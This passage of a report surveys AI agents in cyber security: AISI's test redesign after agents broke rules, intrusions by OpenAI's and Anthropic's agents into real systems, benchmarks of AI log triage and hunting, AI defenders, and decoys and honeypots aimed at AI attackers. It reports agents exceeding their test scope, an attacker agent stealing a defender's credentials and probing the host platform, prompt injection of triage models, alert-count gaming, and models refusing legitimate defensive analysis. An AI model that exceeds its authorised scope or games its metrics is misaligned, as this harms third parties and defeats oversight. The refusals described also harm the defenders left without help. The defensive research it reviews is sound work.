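The redesign addresses some of the reasons agents broke the rules. AISI had misconfigured the prompts in some of the July runs, so that agents wrongly believed they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, and in August it planned to check that agents could solve each task by the intended route. This cannot fully solve the problem, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they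 needed. The check also could not apply to a range like Zero Energy, which had no intended route, so safety there had to depend on isolation and monitoring.

The changes also make AISI's tests less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and agents used it to download tools. An offline test may therefore underestimate what an agent could do in a real attack. After what happened in July, this seems a reasonable trade-off, especially since evaluators can put copies of common tools inside the range.

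### Ciaran Martin's objection

Ciaran Martin, the first chief executive of the NCSC, supported AISI's plans but thought people were making too much of the incidents. In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, written just after AISI's disclosure, he argued that the real harm from the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases was negligible and "arguably it is zero". He wrote that an intrusion may be illegal and alarming but is not damage in itself.

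He also saw the incidents as failures of test procedure. The testers had removed normal safety features from powerful agents and had not fully monitored them in real time. He was not sure that someone watching could have stopped the agents. He proposed monitoring every test, always with the power to stop the agent. He pointed out that AISI's test took place the week after OpenAI's disclosure, so an immediate change of practice would have prevented the AISI incident.

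Martin quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer, making a similar point: "Relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough." In this report's terms, both men are saying that testers need automated prevention or active defence as well as logs and alerts.

Martin was also concerned that the incidents were distracting people from worse threats. He contrasted their coverage with the muted response to a suspected Iranian attack on water systems in Minnesota, which he said had nothing to do with AI. His point about priorities is fair, since interrupting a water supply could hurt far more people than taking a few hundred rows from a company's database.

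He is also largely right about procedure. A working network block would have prevented the intrusions by Anthropic's agents, and AISI admits that it did not revisit its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic also considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is a model's tendency to act as its developers intend.

The claim about harm is a little too strong. Anthropic's agents took working credentials from real companies, which then had to repair their systems. The harm stayed small largely because the agents had a narrow goal, as at Hugging Face. AISI also says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

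The Medicare case, which became public after Martin wrote, weakens his argument that such behaviour is specific to highly artificial hacking tests. The agent was doing the kind of research people commonly ask AI systems to do, and it broke into a server after failing to get data elsewhere. Better practices for running cyber evaluations would not necessarily have applied to it. However, it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model, so the case does not show that ordinary users' agents behave this way.

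Even if Martin were right about harm, that would have little bearing on whether companies can detect intruders, because a company that misses an intruder who does no damage may also miss one who does.

### Evidence about ordinary organisations' defences

The public record of criminal attacks includes only intrusions that somebody detected. In the cases in this section, Anthropic and OpenAI found the intrusions in their own transcripts, whether or not the victims had noticed, so the transcripts can reveal monitoring failures that the victims would never have reported.

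The sample is tiny, however. Services Australia and the two companies that Anthropic reached all missed the intrusions. If they were a random sample, three misses out of three would be consistent with a true miss rate as low as 37%, at a one-sided 95% confidence level. Hugging Face, which did detect its intruders, faced hundreds of agents over a weekend. The Medicare intrusion involved one agent and apparently lasted about an hour, so there was probably much less to detect.

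The victims were also a skewed sample. One of Anthropic's agents scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, and across the three incidents Claude relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Organisations with such weaknesses probably also have worse monitoring than average. The Medicare portal was old, and after the breach Services Australia began considering options for retiring it. Haigh's advice to take old systems offline if nobody can monitor them properly seems to fit this case, although the agency has not said what monitoring the portal had.

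There is no evidence in these cases that an agent's speed or unusual behaviour caused the victims to miss the intrusion. A person using the same weak password or flaw might also have gone unnoticed. Deciding between these explanations would require the victims' logs, with the times of any alerts.

OpenAI could provide better evidence than any of these cases. It knows when its agents entered each organisation, and it has been in contact with more than 100 of the organisations. If it asked how many had already noticed the intrusion, and 20 out of 100 said yes, the share of victims that notice similar incidents would probably be between 13% and 29%. If it also separated brief visits from long intrusions and reported the time of each victim's first alert, readers could see whether the organisations that missed an agent had any realistic chance to catch it.

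## AI systems that read logs and alerts

At the federal agency in the GeoServer case, an alert went unread for days. At OpenAI, the agents' messages were on a server for more than a week before anyone looked at them. A language model can read such records at any hour, even when the security team is at home. How much this helps a passive defence depends on which of two jobs the model does.

Triage means sorting the alerts that detection software has raised into false alarms and those that need investigation. Threat hunting means searching the logs for attacks that raised no alert. In AISI's cloud exercise, triage could have helped with the advanced system, which flagged some of the agent's behaviour. The basic system raised no alerts, so only a hunt through the logs could have found the agent.

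### Clearing the queue of alerts

Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which SOCs received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them, about 3,000, unreviewed. In some workplaces, up to 99% of alerts are false alarms, as one would expect from Axelsson's arithmetic.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that experimental AI agents have, in certain settings, roughly halved the number of alerts that people need to review. The team in the earlier example could read 1,100 alerts a day but received 2,010. Halving the alerts it received would leave 1,005 a day, so the backlog would stop growing and a new alert would no longer wait four days. In a controlled test by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, analysts with AI assistance were more accurate and finished investigations 45% to 61% faster than those without it.

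Few independent evaluations have been done in working SOCs, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge, so most figures come from companies that sell the software. One such company, Stellar Cyber, tested its triage product in customers' networks for 124 days. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour in Stellar Cyber’s agentic auto triage trials* reports that the company evaluated 138,475 alerts and that its software and human analysts reached the same verdict 99.7% of the time. The company estimates that the software saved each analyst 19 minutes an hour.

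The published accounts disagree about how many alerts the software closed. According to Help Net Security, it closed 8,047 alerts as false alarms, which was 64% of its verdicts, and passed 1,875 to analysts as real threats. That implies about 12,600 verdicts, or 9% of the 138,475 alerts. But Stellar Cyber says in its announcement that the software closed 64% of all the alerts, which would be about 88,600. The software may have grouped several alerts into one case, but neither company says so. Stellar Cyber also calls the study "independent", although the figures come from its own reports to its customers.

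Even if the 99.7% agreement figure is accurate, it doesn't show which kind of alert the software and the analysts disagreed on. If the figure covers 12,600 verdicts, they disagreed on about 38. Analysts would have lost a few hours if all 38 were harmless alerts that the software passed on to them. But if all 38 were real threats that it closed, it would have missed about 2% of the real threats, and a single missed intruder could cause serious damage.

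The trials may also be better evidence about deceptive emails than about intruders moving between servers, because Stellar Cyber says it trained its machine-learning models on phishing.

### Agreeing with analysts who are wrong

Analysts make mistakes too, and software that agrees with them may repeat those mistakes. CISA's red teams, which test organisations' defences by attacking them with permission, have recorded some examples. The Security Gator, a security newsletter, describes a CISA advisory about a government services organisation whose SOC received alerts about the red team but did not respond. The alerts were rated low or medium severity and were hidden among thousands of false alarms, many of them rated higher. Triage software might have helped, because it could have read the low-rated alerts too.

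In another incident from the same advisory, defenders investigated a real alert but could not find out who owned the affected server or how people normally used it. They eventually marked the alert as a false alarm. Software without that information might well have reached the same verdict, which would have counted as agreement in the trial.

Results from the security vendor Elastic's own SOC support this explanation. Elastic reports that the share of its AI agents' verdicts that were correct rose from 60% to 92% after it gave them more context, with no change of model. The context included the investigation guide for each detection rule, data on how risky each user was, and analysts' reasons for closing cases under the same rule in the previous 30 days. This suggests that an organisation with poor records of its own machines would gain less from buying a better model. Relying on past closures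 is risky, however. If analysts wrongly closed an alert last week because they didn't recognise a server, an agent that learns from their reasons may wrongly close a similar one this week.

Triage software's agreement with analysts and its accuracy on alerts don't measure how many attacks raised no alert. Suppose ten intruders enter a company's network in a year and its detection rules raise alerts about four of them. If the software and the analysts correctly identify all four, the software scores 100% on both measures while six intruders are still inside. Measuring misses like these requires a test in which someone knows where the attacks are.

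### Hunting through raw logs

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) describes a test of AI agents that read logs. All three researchers work for Simbian, a company that sells AI agents for security operations. They built 26 attack scenarios from recordings of 105 real attack procedures, and changed the times and names so that a model could not recognise the recordings. Each test gave an AI agent a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log entries. According to The Indian Express, 1% to 5% of the entries were malicious.

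The agent had to find these entries by writing database queries, with no questions to point it towards the evidence, and then submit the exact time of each malicious event. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the evidence for every tactic in the scenarios. Tactics are categories of attackers' aims, such as lateral movement, in the public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK. Chona and colleagues consider this pass mark the minimum for letting a model hunt without supervision.

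The paper's abstract gives results for five models, and Simbian announced results for eleven later in April. None passed. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* gives these figures for three of the eleven:

| Model | Coverage score | Malicious events found | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 4.49% | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 2.24% | $1.07 |
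| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 1.44% | $0.19 |

Opus 4.6 scored highest. Its two results are consistent because they measure different things. The Indian Express describes coverage as the share of attack stages that the model detected, and a model can detect a stage without finding every log entry the stage produced. For example, if an attack has ten stages that each leave 250 log entries, an agent that finds about 22 entries in each of five stages has covered half the attack but found only about 4.5% of the entries.

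Ambuj Kumar, Simbian's chief executive and a co-author of the paper, told The Indian Express that the best model found 44 or 45 flags out of 100, where a flag is one malicious event. The model actually found between four and five out of 100. Kumar's figure is close to its coverage score, which is a separate measure.

### Why the models missed so much

The Indian Express reports that Opus 4.6's queries returned 159 malicious events on average, of which it reported 113. It left out the other 46, or 29%. Some of these may have looked harmless on their own. Black Hat MEA points out that normal administrative work can resemble reconnaissance, and that a clue may make sense only when read alongside a second one that appears 40,000 entries later.

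The model missed far more events by never retrieving them than by failing to report those it had retrieved. If 113 events were about 4% of the total, each scenario contained between 2,500 and 3,000 events. Reporting all 159 retrieved events would have raised the score only to 5% or 6%.

The rules of the test explain part of this. Each agent could make 50 queries, according to Black Hat MEA, and saw ten entries at a time, according to The Indian Express. If each query showed only ten entries, an agent could see at most 500. Even if all of those were malicious, they would be only about a fifth of the malicious events. (An agent could get round this limit by writing queries that packed several events into one line.) Assuming ten entries per query, Opus 4.6 made too few searches but aimed them well, since nearly a third of the entries it retrieved were malicious, compared with at most 5% of the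 log.

Simbian found that some models stopped before using all their queries because they treated the task as complete. An attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked, but a defender does not know how many malicious events exist, so it has no obvious point to stop. In a real intrusion, a model that stopped early might report one stolen account and miss two others that the intruder still controls.

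A score of 4.49% may understate how useful the models are. One correct report could be enough for a security team to start investigating an intruder, and Opus 4.6 correctly reported an average of 113 of the 2,500 events. Finding most of the events matters more later, when the team has to identify every machine and account the intruder used.

The value of those reports depends on how many harmless entries the model also reported. Neither Simbian's announcement nor the press coverage includes that number. An analyst could easily work with 113 correct reports among 200, but not among 20,000. Every scenario also contained an attack, whereas most hunts on a real network should find nothing. A model that always reports something would waste a great deal of analysts' time there.

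Simbian also benefits from the result, because it sells the kind of additional software that it argues models need to guide their investigations. In its announcement, the company claims 95% accuracy for its own system in customers' networks, but does not define accuracy or report the system's score on the benchmark, so the 95% cannot be compared with the 4.49%. The agents in the test used only a simple loop of reasoning and queries. A better-designed system would probably do better, but the announcement does not show by how much.

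### Newer models and other tests

Simbian has tested at least one model newer than Opus 4.6. MSSP Alert lists Claude Opus 4.7 among the models that failed in April. In June, Infosec Conferences' *Why LLMs Fail in the SOC* (2026), a notice for a Simbian webinar, mentioned twelve models and 858 runs, still without a pass. Eleven models attempting 26 scenarios three times each would make exactly 858 runs, so the notice may count models differently. None of these accounts mentions the Astra models that solved Zero Energy, so the benchmark is weak evidence about what the best models can do now.

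Models released after April have done very well on an easier kind of log investigation. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on a public contest from Splunk, a company whose software stores and searches logs. In the contest, an agent answers 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%.

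The agent learns what to look for from the contest's questions. For 23 of the 31 questions, Kassianik and colleagues also supplied context from earlier ones, and an agent that answered wrongly received a hint but lost some points. Splunk published the contest in 2017, so models may have seen the answers in training. Kassianik and colleagues found that some models could answer many of the questions without looking at the logs. The high scores therefore show that models can follow up a known incident, but are poor evidence that they could discover one.

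Searching more did not reliably raise scores either. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made nearly 500 more tool calls. Fable 5 scored 88.4% with the fewest calls of any model they list. A larger query limit on Simbian's benchmark might therefore help some models much less than others.

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on a task between triage and hunting. The researchers, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, attacked ten cloud machines and copied each disk. They gave the models these copies and the alerts from a security product. They designed the attacks so that only 30% to 40% of the intruder's actions could raise an alert. The rest left traces on the disk, such as altered files and settings.

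The models were good at following up the alerts but often missed changes that triggered no alert. They averaged 75.4% for finding malicious files, programs and network addresses, and 58.8% for finding the mechanisms an intruder had installed to keep access after a restart or clean-up. No model found and fixed everything on any machine.

The models still did much better than conventional software. A traditional scan of the same disks scored 43.6% for malicious files, programs and addresses, and 2.1% for the mechanisms that preserve an attacker's access. A model that finds more than half of these mechanisms would be a large improvement for a company that now relies on such scans.

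Three AI models graded the reports against checklists that security experts had written, and all three were also being tested. Alibaba also has a commercial interest, because it makes the Qwen models, which did well, although Claude Opus 4.7 came first overall. More importantly, the models were told that each machine had been compromised, so *SecRespond*, like Simbian's benchmark, does not show how often a model would raise a false alarm about a healthy machine.

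*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents and security, finds fewer benchmarks for defence than for attack, so better evidence may take time.

### Text that misleads a model, and models that refuse

A log contains text that the intruder chose, such as the names of files and accounts or the contents of a web request. Language models do not reliably distinguish their instructions from the material they read, so an intruder could plant text that a model treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. A model might follow an instruction in a file name and close the alert, whereas a human analyst would probably become suspicious. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that the tools connected to a triage system can also be vulnerable. Organisations can limit the damage by keeping original logs where the model cannot change them, and by having people or a separate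 system check a sample of the alerts the model closes.

A model can also go wrong without interference. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that a system rewarded for reducing the number of alerts might do so at the expense of detecting attacks. Its owners would see a shorter queue whether the system had removed false alarms or missed attacks.

Safeguards against misuse can also make models refuse to help defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models would not analyse its attackers' commands. In *SecRespond*, Opus 4.7 refused every attempt to investigate a machine infected by a self-spreading malicious package, so Wang and colleagues calculated its overall score from the other nine machines. Kassianik and colleagues recorded refusals in 5 of Fable 5's 93 attempts at the Splunk questions and none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusing 5% of ordinary questions might be tolerable, but a model that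 refuses to investigate a whole type of attack leaves the defender without its help throughout such an incident.

OpenAI's trusted-access programme, which later admitted Hugging Face, gives vetted defenders less restricted models, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A company would need to apply before an attack, because an approval that takes days would come too late if the intruder finishes in hours. The company could also keep an open-weight model ready on its own machines.

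### Who may act on the verdict

Many security teams do not yet use AI agents, even to read logs and alerts. Flashpoint, a security company that sells threat intelligence, published a survey on 13 October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 25% of the teams surveyed were using AI agents for defence and 20% were running closed pilots. Another 35% were considering adoption within 12 to 24 months, and 20% had no plans to test agents. These figures do not measure how well the agents work.

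Teams that were using or piloting agents gave them tasks such as retrieving information, ranking alerts and, in some cases, blocking network addresses. Many were reluctant to let an agent make larger decisions. One respondent said, "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow." Teams also worried about leaks of sensitive data, regulation, cost and whether they could audit what an agent had done.

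That is a good reason for caution about closing alerts, because a wrongly closed alert leaves the queue, where an analyst might still have seen it. It is a weaker reason when the intruder can finish before an analyst reaches the alert. Stellar Cyber keeps a human review step in its product, and its spokeswoman, Lisa Liu, expects this to continue for the foreseeable future. The delay added by the review depends on whether a reviewer is on duty.

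In the earlier Saturday example, the agent worked from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. and set off an alert at 2:10. Suppose triage software reads the alert within a minute and correctly identifies an intrusion. If the software can only move the alert to the top of Monday's queue, the agent still gets the customer database. If it can call an analyst at home who has permission to isolate the machines, and the response again takes two hours, the team cuts the agent off at about 4:11 p.m., with almost half of its work still to do.

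## AI defenders and decoys that act against an intruder

In the Saturday example, software allowed to isolate machines on its own could have acted within a minute of the alert, two hours before the analyst at home. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can actively defend against AI attackers by investigating an intrusion and then acting against it.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, reports that AI defenders cut an AI attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. This range excludes the paper's weaker defences, and some of the 0% results came from defenders that made the network unreachable for everyone.

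### An AI attacker against AI defenders

The attacker in every defended run was Claude Opus 4.6 with standard security-testing tools. It had the address of an entry point but no map of the network or passwords for it. The researchers gave it no tactical advice, although they typed "continue" when it paused during long sessions.

The tests used three tiers of simulated network. The first was a pair of training labs from the company Hack The Box, which allowed no defenders and so showed only what the attacker could do. On the larger lab, which had 15 machines, Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 flags, the hidden strings that prove an agent reached its target. Another run captured 19, but the agent had looked up published solutions. The second tier was MHBench, an open-source platform with networks of up to 30 machines and a 60-minute limit per run. The third was a pair of exercises from CYBER RANGES,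 a company that builds training networks for military and government clients.

The defending agents read logs and network traffic at intervals. If they saw signs of an intruder, they could block its address, stop its programs, change passwords, isolate machines or set up decoys. On MHBench, the researchers tried three ways of placing them:

| Defence | Flags captured, 6-machine network | Flags captured, 30-machine network |
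|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18–21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The researchers ran each defence with Opus 4.6 and with alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware, and the two models produced almost identical results. The paper reports only one run for each combination, but the intruder captured no flags in any of the eight runs where the defence covered every machine, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A single agent controlling all 30 machines cost as little as $1.31.

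A defensive agent on a single machine helped little because the attacker went around it. On the small network, the attacker broke into a second web server that had the same flaw. The paper reports 33% success for one such defender on the large network, but the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags, the same number as with no defender. The 33% is the other 10 flags, which the attacker never reached in either case.

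The defenders on MHBench had no head start, but they finished their first round of changes in 3 to 15 minutes, whereas an attacker facing no defender took 22 to 29 minutes to capture its first flag. The defenders therefore won mainly by closing the network before the attacker got in, so their wins are little evidence of whether they could recognise an intruder from logs.

On the large network, the defenders' firewall rules made every server unreachable to everyone. Switching off all 30 machines would have produced the same score. The paper's score was based on captured flags, not working services, so a defence could earn 100% even if it stopped the whole company from working.

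### Two larger exercises

In the CYBER RANGES exercises, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had a full description of the network, administrator passwords for every machine and access to the monitoring tools. The researchers measured success by the number of machines the attacker fully controlled.

| Network | Defender | Length of session | Machines controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
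| Technology company | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Health provider and government agency | None, first session | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Health provider and government agency | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Health provider and government agency | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

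On the second network, the defender, Opus 4.6, used alerts to contain the attack without human help. The monitoring system produced 4,157 alerts. The defender recognised the attack after 32 minutes and blocked the attacker's address 16 minutes later. The attacker spent about six more hours trying to get round the block and failed.

The paper compares this result with an attacker that faced no defence and took over 16 machines, including one beyond the original 15. But that attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions. In its first session, which was closer in length to the defended ones, it took over three firewalls, so three machines against none is a fairer comparison.

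Even that difference may be partly due to the network. The attacker also ended at zero against the alias2-mini defender, although that defender never detected the attack and put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones under threat. Strong passwords and limits on repeated logins had already stopped the attacker.

The technology company's network had no such protection, and Opus 4.6 lost there. It changed all the domain's passwords, and the monitoring system logged the commands, which contained the new passwords. But Opus 4.6 had left the factory login on that system. The attacker logged in to it, read an administrator's new password in the logs and used it to take control of the domain.

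The defended attack lasted three times as long as the best undefended one. But the attacker had the domain's credentials after about four and a half hours, so the defence delayed this decisive step less than the later damage. The defender detected the attack about two hours in. If it had called a human analyst then, the analyst would have had roughly two and a half hours to notice the exposed monitoring system before the attacker got the credentials.

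The smaller model detected the attack on this network after about 20 minutes, six times sooner than Opus 4.6 (the paper says ten times). It did not change any passwords afterwards, and four hours in it locked itself out by disabling password logins on its own machine before it had set up another way to connect. Its early detection did not change the number of machines lost.

In one early experiment, a flaw in the test environment let the attacker bypass the defences. The attacker and defender shared a machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions and used the administrator credentials they contained. The researchers then gave each agent its own machine.

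When blocked, the attackers also targeted the platform that hosted the network and the defender's machine, so the researchers told them that both were off limits, a restriction real intruders wouldn't face. The attackers were also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and the researchers acknowledge that their results probably overestimate how well the defenders detect attacks. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which publishes the software that ran the agents, or for CYBER RANGES.

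These results suggest that an AI defender with full access can act on alerts within an hour, but that one overlooked password can undo its work. The attacker was several generations older than the Astra models that solved Zero Energy, so the tests cannot show how the same defenders would fare against the best current agents.

### How a decoy turns curiosity into an alert

The Opus 4.6 defender had to interpret thousands of alerts, but a decoy can give a defender the same warning with a single alert. The organisation plants a false file, password or server that nobody needs for their work. An intruder exploring the network does not know it is a decoy and may open the file or try the password, which sends an alert.

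Decoys have an advantage in Axelsson's arithmetic because few innocent events involve them. Suppose one intruder a year enters a company and has a four-in-five chance of touching a decoy, while staff touch one by mistake twice a year. About 29% of decoy alerts would then be real, compared with 1% in the earlier example. The security team would also have only about three alerts a year to investigate, so none would wait in a queue.

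A decoy that only raises an alert is a passive defence, and someone has to respond to the alert. A decoy becomes part of an active defence when it misleads the intruder, or when people or software use the alert to investigate and cut the intruder off. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky proposed decoys and traps that would exploit weaknesses of language models, such as their biases and limited memory.

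### Horizon3's comparison of models and people

In June 2026, the security company Horizon3 published *Hacking the Hackers*, a white paper comparing how often AI models and people take decoys. Its researchers, Prinos, Brush and Denton, gave 21 models from ten providers 174 snapshots of the kind of data an attacker sees during reconnaissance, such as file listings and web traffic. The snapshots contained harmless items, real weaknesses and decoys.

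The models took the decoys 78.5% of the time on average, ranging from 61% to 92% by model. The 47 human participants in an earlier study, *Honeyquest* (2024), took decoys 37% of the time.

The models had in effect been warned about decoys. The blogger hrbrmstr (2026) explains in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that the models had to mark which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps. The human participants had also completed a tutorial on labelling and marking the snapshots.

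In Horizon3's test of 21 models, when a model identified a decoy in its written reasoning, it still marked it for attack 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 98% of decoys and Llama 4 Maverick recognised 10%, but they marked similar shares of all decoys for attack (73% and 68%). Horizon3 found almost no correlation between recognising decoys and avoiding them, although with so few models it could have missed a moderate one.

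The headline comparison probably exaggerates how susceptible the models are to decoys. They identified 77.6% of the real weaknesses, almost the same as the share of decoys they took. People identified 44% of the weaknesses and took 37% of the decoys. Neither group distinguished weaknesses from decoys well, so much of the gap may exist only because models mark more lines as worth attacking. Marking an extra line also carried no penalty, whereas a real intruder who touches a decoy risks losing access.

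The study reports 10,962 decisions, three for each model on each snapshot. Repeated answers from one model to the same snapshot are not independent evidence. The models made each decision in a single turn, without tools or memory, so the study measured judgement during reconnaissance, not an agent's behaviour over a whole attack.

In this test, people targeted real weaknesses 22% less when a decoy was present, but the models' targeting did not reliably change. Horizon3 therefore recommends decoys for detection and warns companies to assume that the real target is still under attack. This advice is sensible because an agent can follow several leads at once.

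Horizon3 has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI software that tests companies' defences. It announced in August that it had raised $250 million. The Straits Times quotes Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, as claiming that well-placed decoys, combined with processes to contain an attack, can "render AI attackers completely obsolete". He conceded that a capable attacker may recognise a decoy, and recommended fixing flaws and limiting access as well.

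### Decoys in the path of a working agent

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested agents that attacked a simulated service holding records and could act on what they found. In the first test, a small model found a real leaked credential, used it to copy the records and never touched the nearby decoys. Ghifiardi ran this test only once with each kind of decoy, but it shows that an agent with a working route to the records has no need to explore.

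In a larger test of 60 sessions, Ghifiardi separated the effect of fixing the leak from the effect of adding a decoy:

| Condition | Records copied | Attacker identified and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by a decoy credential | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All the prevention came from closing the leak, and the decoy added detection. The decoy worked here because it was exactly where the agent would look. The agent's instructions described the relevant routes, so it could easily find the decoy. Both models in the study were also very small, and Ghifiardi tested only one kind of service.

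A decoy credential might have exposed OpenAI's agents on the package server in July, since they used credentials they found. But if they already had working credentials, they might have ignored the decoy, as Ghifiardi's first agent did.

Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, tested seven stronger models in *Making attacking agents pay* (2026). In 773 runs, the models tried to reach protected data, run code or gain wider permissions in a cloud environment. All the runs included ordinary decoys that raise alerts. Tracebit then added nine other kinds of decoy designed to waste an agent's time, divert it or make it reveal its intentions.

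Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs without the additional decoys and in 13 of 70 runs with all nine kinds. After five minutes, 41 of the agents without the additional decoys had reached an objective, compared with none of the others. The delay matters because the ordinary decoys may already have warned the security team, which would then have more time to respond.

These agents left real targets alone much more often than Horizon3's results would suggest. One difference is that they had a two-hour limit and had to choose how to use the time. Another is that some decoys made real targets look fake, and agents that were fooled gave up.

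GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model, still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs with all the decoys present, compared with 3 of 10 for Claude Opus and none of 40 for the four weakest performers. Astra's average run took 81 minutes instead of 9, although that includes time after it had reached an objective. Decoys alone would probably not prevent an attack by Astra, but the extra hour might give a defender time to cut it off. Tracebit acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive.

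### Agents that expect decoys

A decoy stops working if the intruder recognises it and stays away. *Rouxii* (2026) tested whether AI agents recognise honeypots, which are decoy systems. Agents recognised them 19% of the time in the ordinary condition and 97% of the time when the researchers equipped them to reason about deception. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that the 97% refers to open-source honeypots, whose designs anyone can study. The result is strong evidence against relying on standard honeypots, but weaker evidence about a false password that a company invents for itself.

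Recognising a decoy also helps an attacker only if it happens early enough. An agent that has to connect to a honeypot to recognise it may already have set off the alert. The models in Horizon3's study often attacked decoys that they had correctly identified, although *Rouxii* suggests that better-prepared agents might not.

Expecting decoys can also make an agent too cautious. According to hrbrmstr, an earlier Tracebit test found that attacking agents, including Claude Opus 4.7, were much less successful when told about possible decoys. Horizon3's researchers have said that the conflict with their own results needs further study. Warned agents may avoid real targets because they cannot tell them from decoys. If so, a company could benefit from letting attackers know that it uses decoys.

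Some decoys depend on weaknesses that developers are trying to remove. Tracebit's first design contained text meant to trigger a model's safeguards and make it stop. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, points out that this defence works only on agents with such safeguards, and expects more attackers to use locally run models without them. *Say Shibboleth* adds that developers increasingly train models to resist instructions hidden in the text they read. A false password will probably stay useful longer, because it exploits an intruder's need for credentials.

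### Honeypots built for AI agents

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose wider use of agent honeypots, decoy systems that attract autonomous attackers and test whether an AI agent is behind an attack. Ordinary honeypots date from at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a hacker in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's network. Such honeypots already record many automated attacks, but they usually cannot distinguish an agent from a person or a simple program.

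Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, built an early example by modifying a standard honeypot to look for visitors that followed instructions hidden in its text and replied faster than a person could. By early 2026, the honeypot had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and identified 14 possible AI agents, three of which showed both behaviours.

Such a small number suggests that autonomous attackers were rare at the time. But the honeypot received only a narrow part of global traffic, mostly opportunistic scans of low-value targets, and its data predates the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn. It could also miss agents that ignored the hidden instructions.

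The proposal would help most with measuring how common agent attacks are. A honeypot's owner can design it to reveal whether a visitor is an agent, which victims' logs seldom do. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that honeypot records could also show which models attackers use, what attackers look for and how often a person steps in. They recommend public funding for research, financial incentives for companies to develop new honeypots, and data collection on agents by organisations that already run them.

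They would also place decoys inside organisations to catch those organisations' own agents acting outside their instructions. An agent trying to operate outside human control would need computing power, money and cloud accounts, so fake versions of these might expose it. They acknowledge that this part of the proposal is more speculative, because a decoy alone cannot show whether an agent is following its operator's orders.

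### The costs of automatic containment

Once an alert is reliable enough, software can act on it without waiting for a person. Ghifiardi connected a real honeypot to a system that cut off anyone who logged in to the honeypot. The system refused the attacker's next request about 0.3 seconds after the login began, while a legitimate user completed all 100 requests. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a research exercise in which a partly autonomous AI system reduced the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. That is still longer than the 72 minutes that the fastest attackers in Palo Alto Networks' data needed to steal data.

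When containment is automatic, a false alarm can cause an outage instead of just wasting an analyst's time. The detector in Axelsson's example raised about 1,000 false alerts a day, so a rule that isolated a machine after each one could disconnect 1,000 machines a day. Decoys are a much better trigger for automatic containment than ordinary detection rules, because a few mistaken decoy alerts a year would do far less harm.

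Legitimate AI agents could weaken that advantage. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent doing authorised work had the correct credential in its instructions but used the decoy it found instead, and the system cut it off. If a company's own agents made this mistake once a month, the share of decoy alerts that were real would fall from 29% to about 5% in the earlier example.

Even when the alarm is real, the response may break something. In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to propose changes to firewalls, routers and machines on simulated company networks, then repeated the original attack. Of the proposed changes, 46.7% both disrupted the attack and kept the network connected, compared with 10.7% for a single agent without specialised helpers. The connection check was basic, so a change could pass while email or payroll was down. The attacker also followed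 a script, whereas an AI agent might have found a way round the changes.

In a factory or water plant, an outage can be worse than an intrusion. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that blocking network traffic there can disrupt physical processes, and that an alert may indicate an attack, an equipment fault or normal variation. They suggest that AI could interpret such alerts while people keep control of the response.

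An intruder who wants to cause disruption could also deliberately set off alerts on many machines so that the defence disconnects them. Ghifiardi's system blocked one way of doing this by rejecting forged and repeated alerts. But it could not distinguish between a real login to the decoy made by mistake, one made to steal data and one made to trigger a disconnection, so it cut off only the user responsible, and only for 15 minutes. Ghifiardi cautions that identifying users by network address could still block innocent people who share an address.

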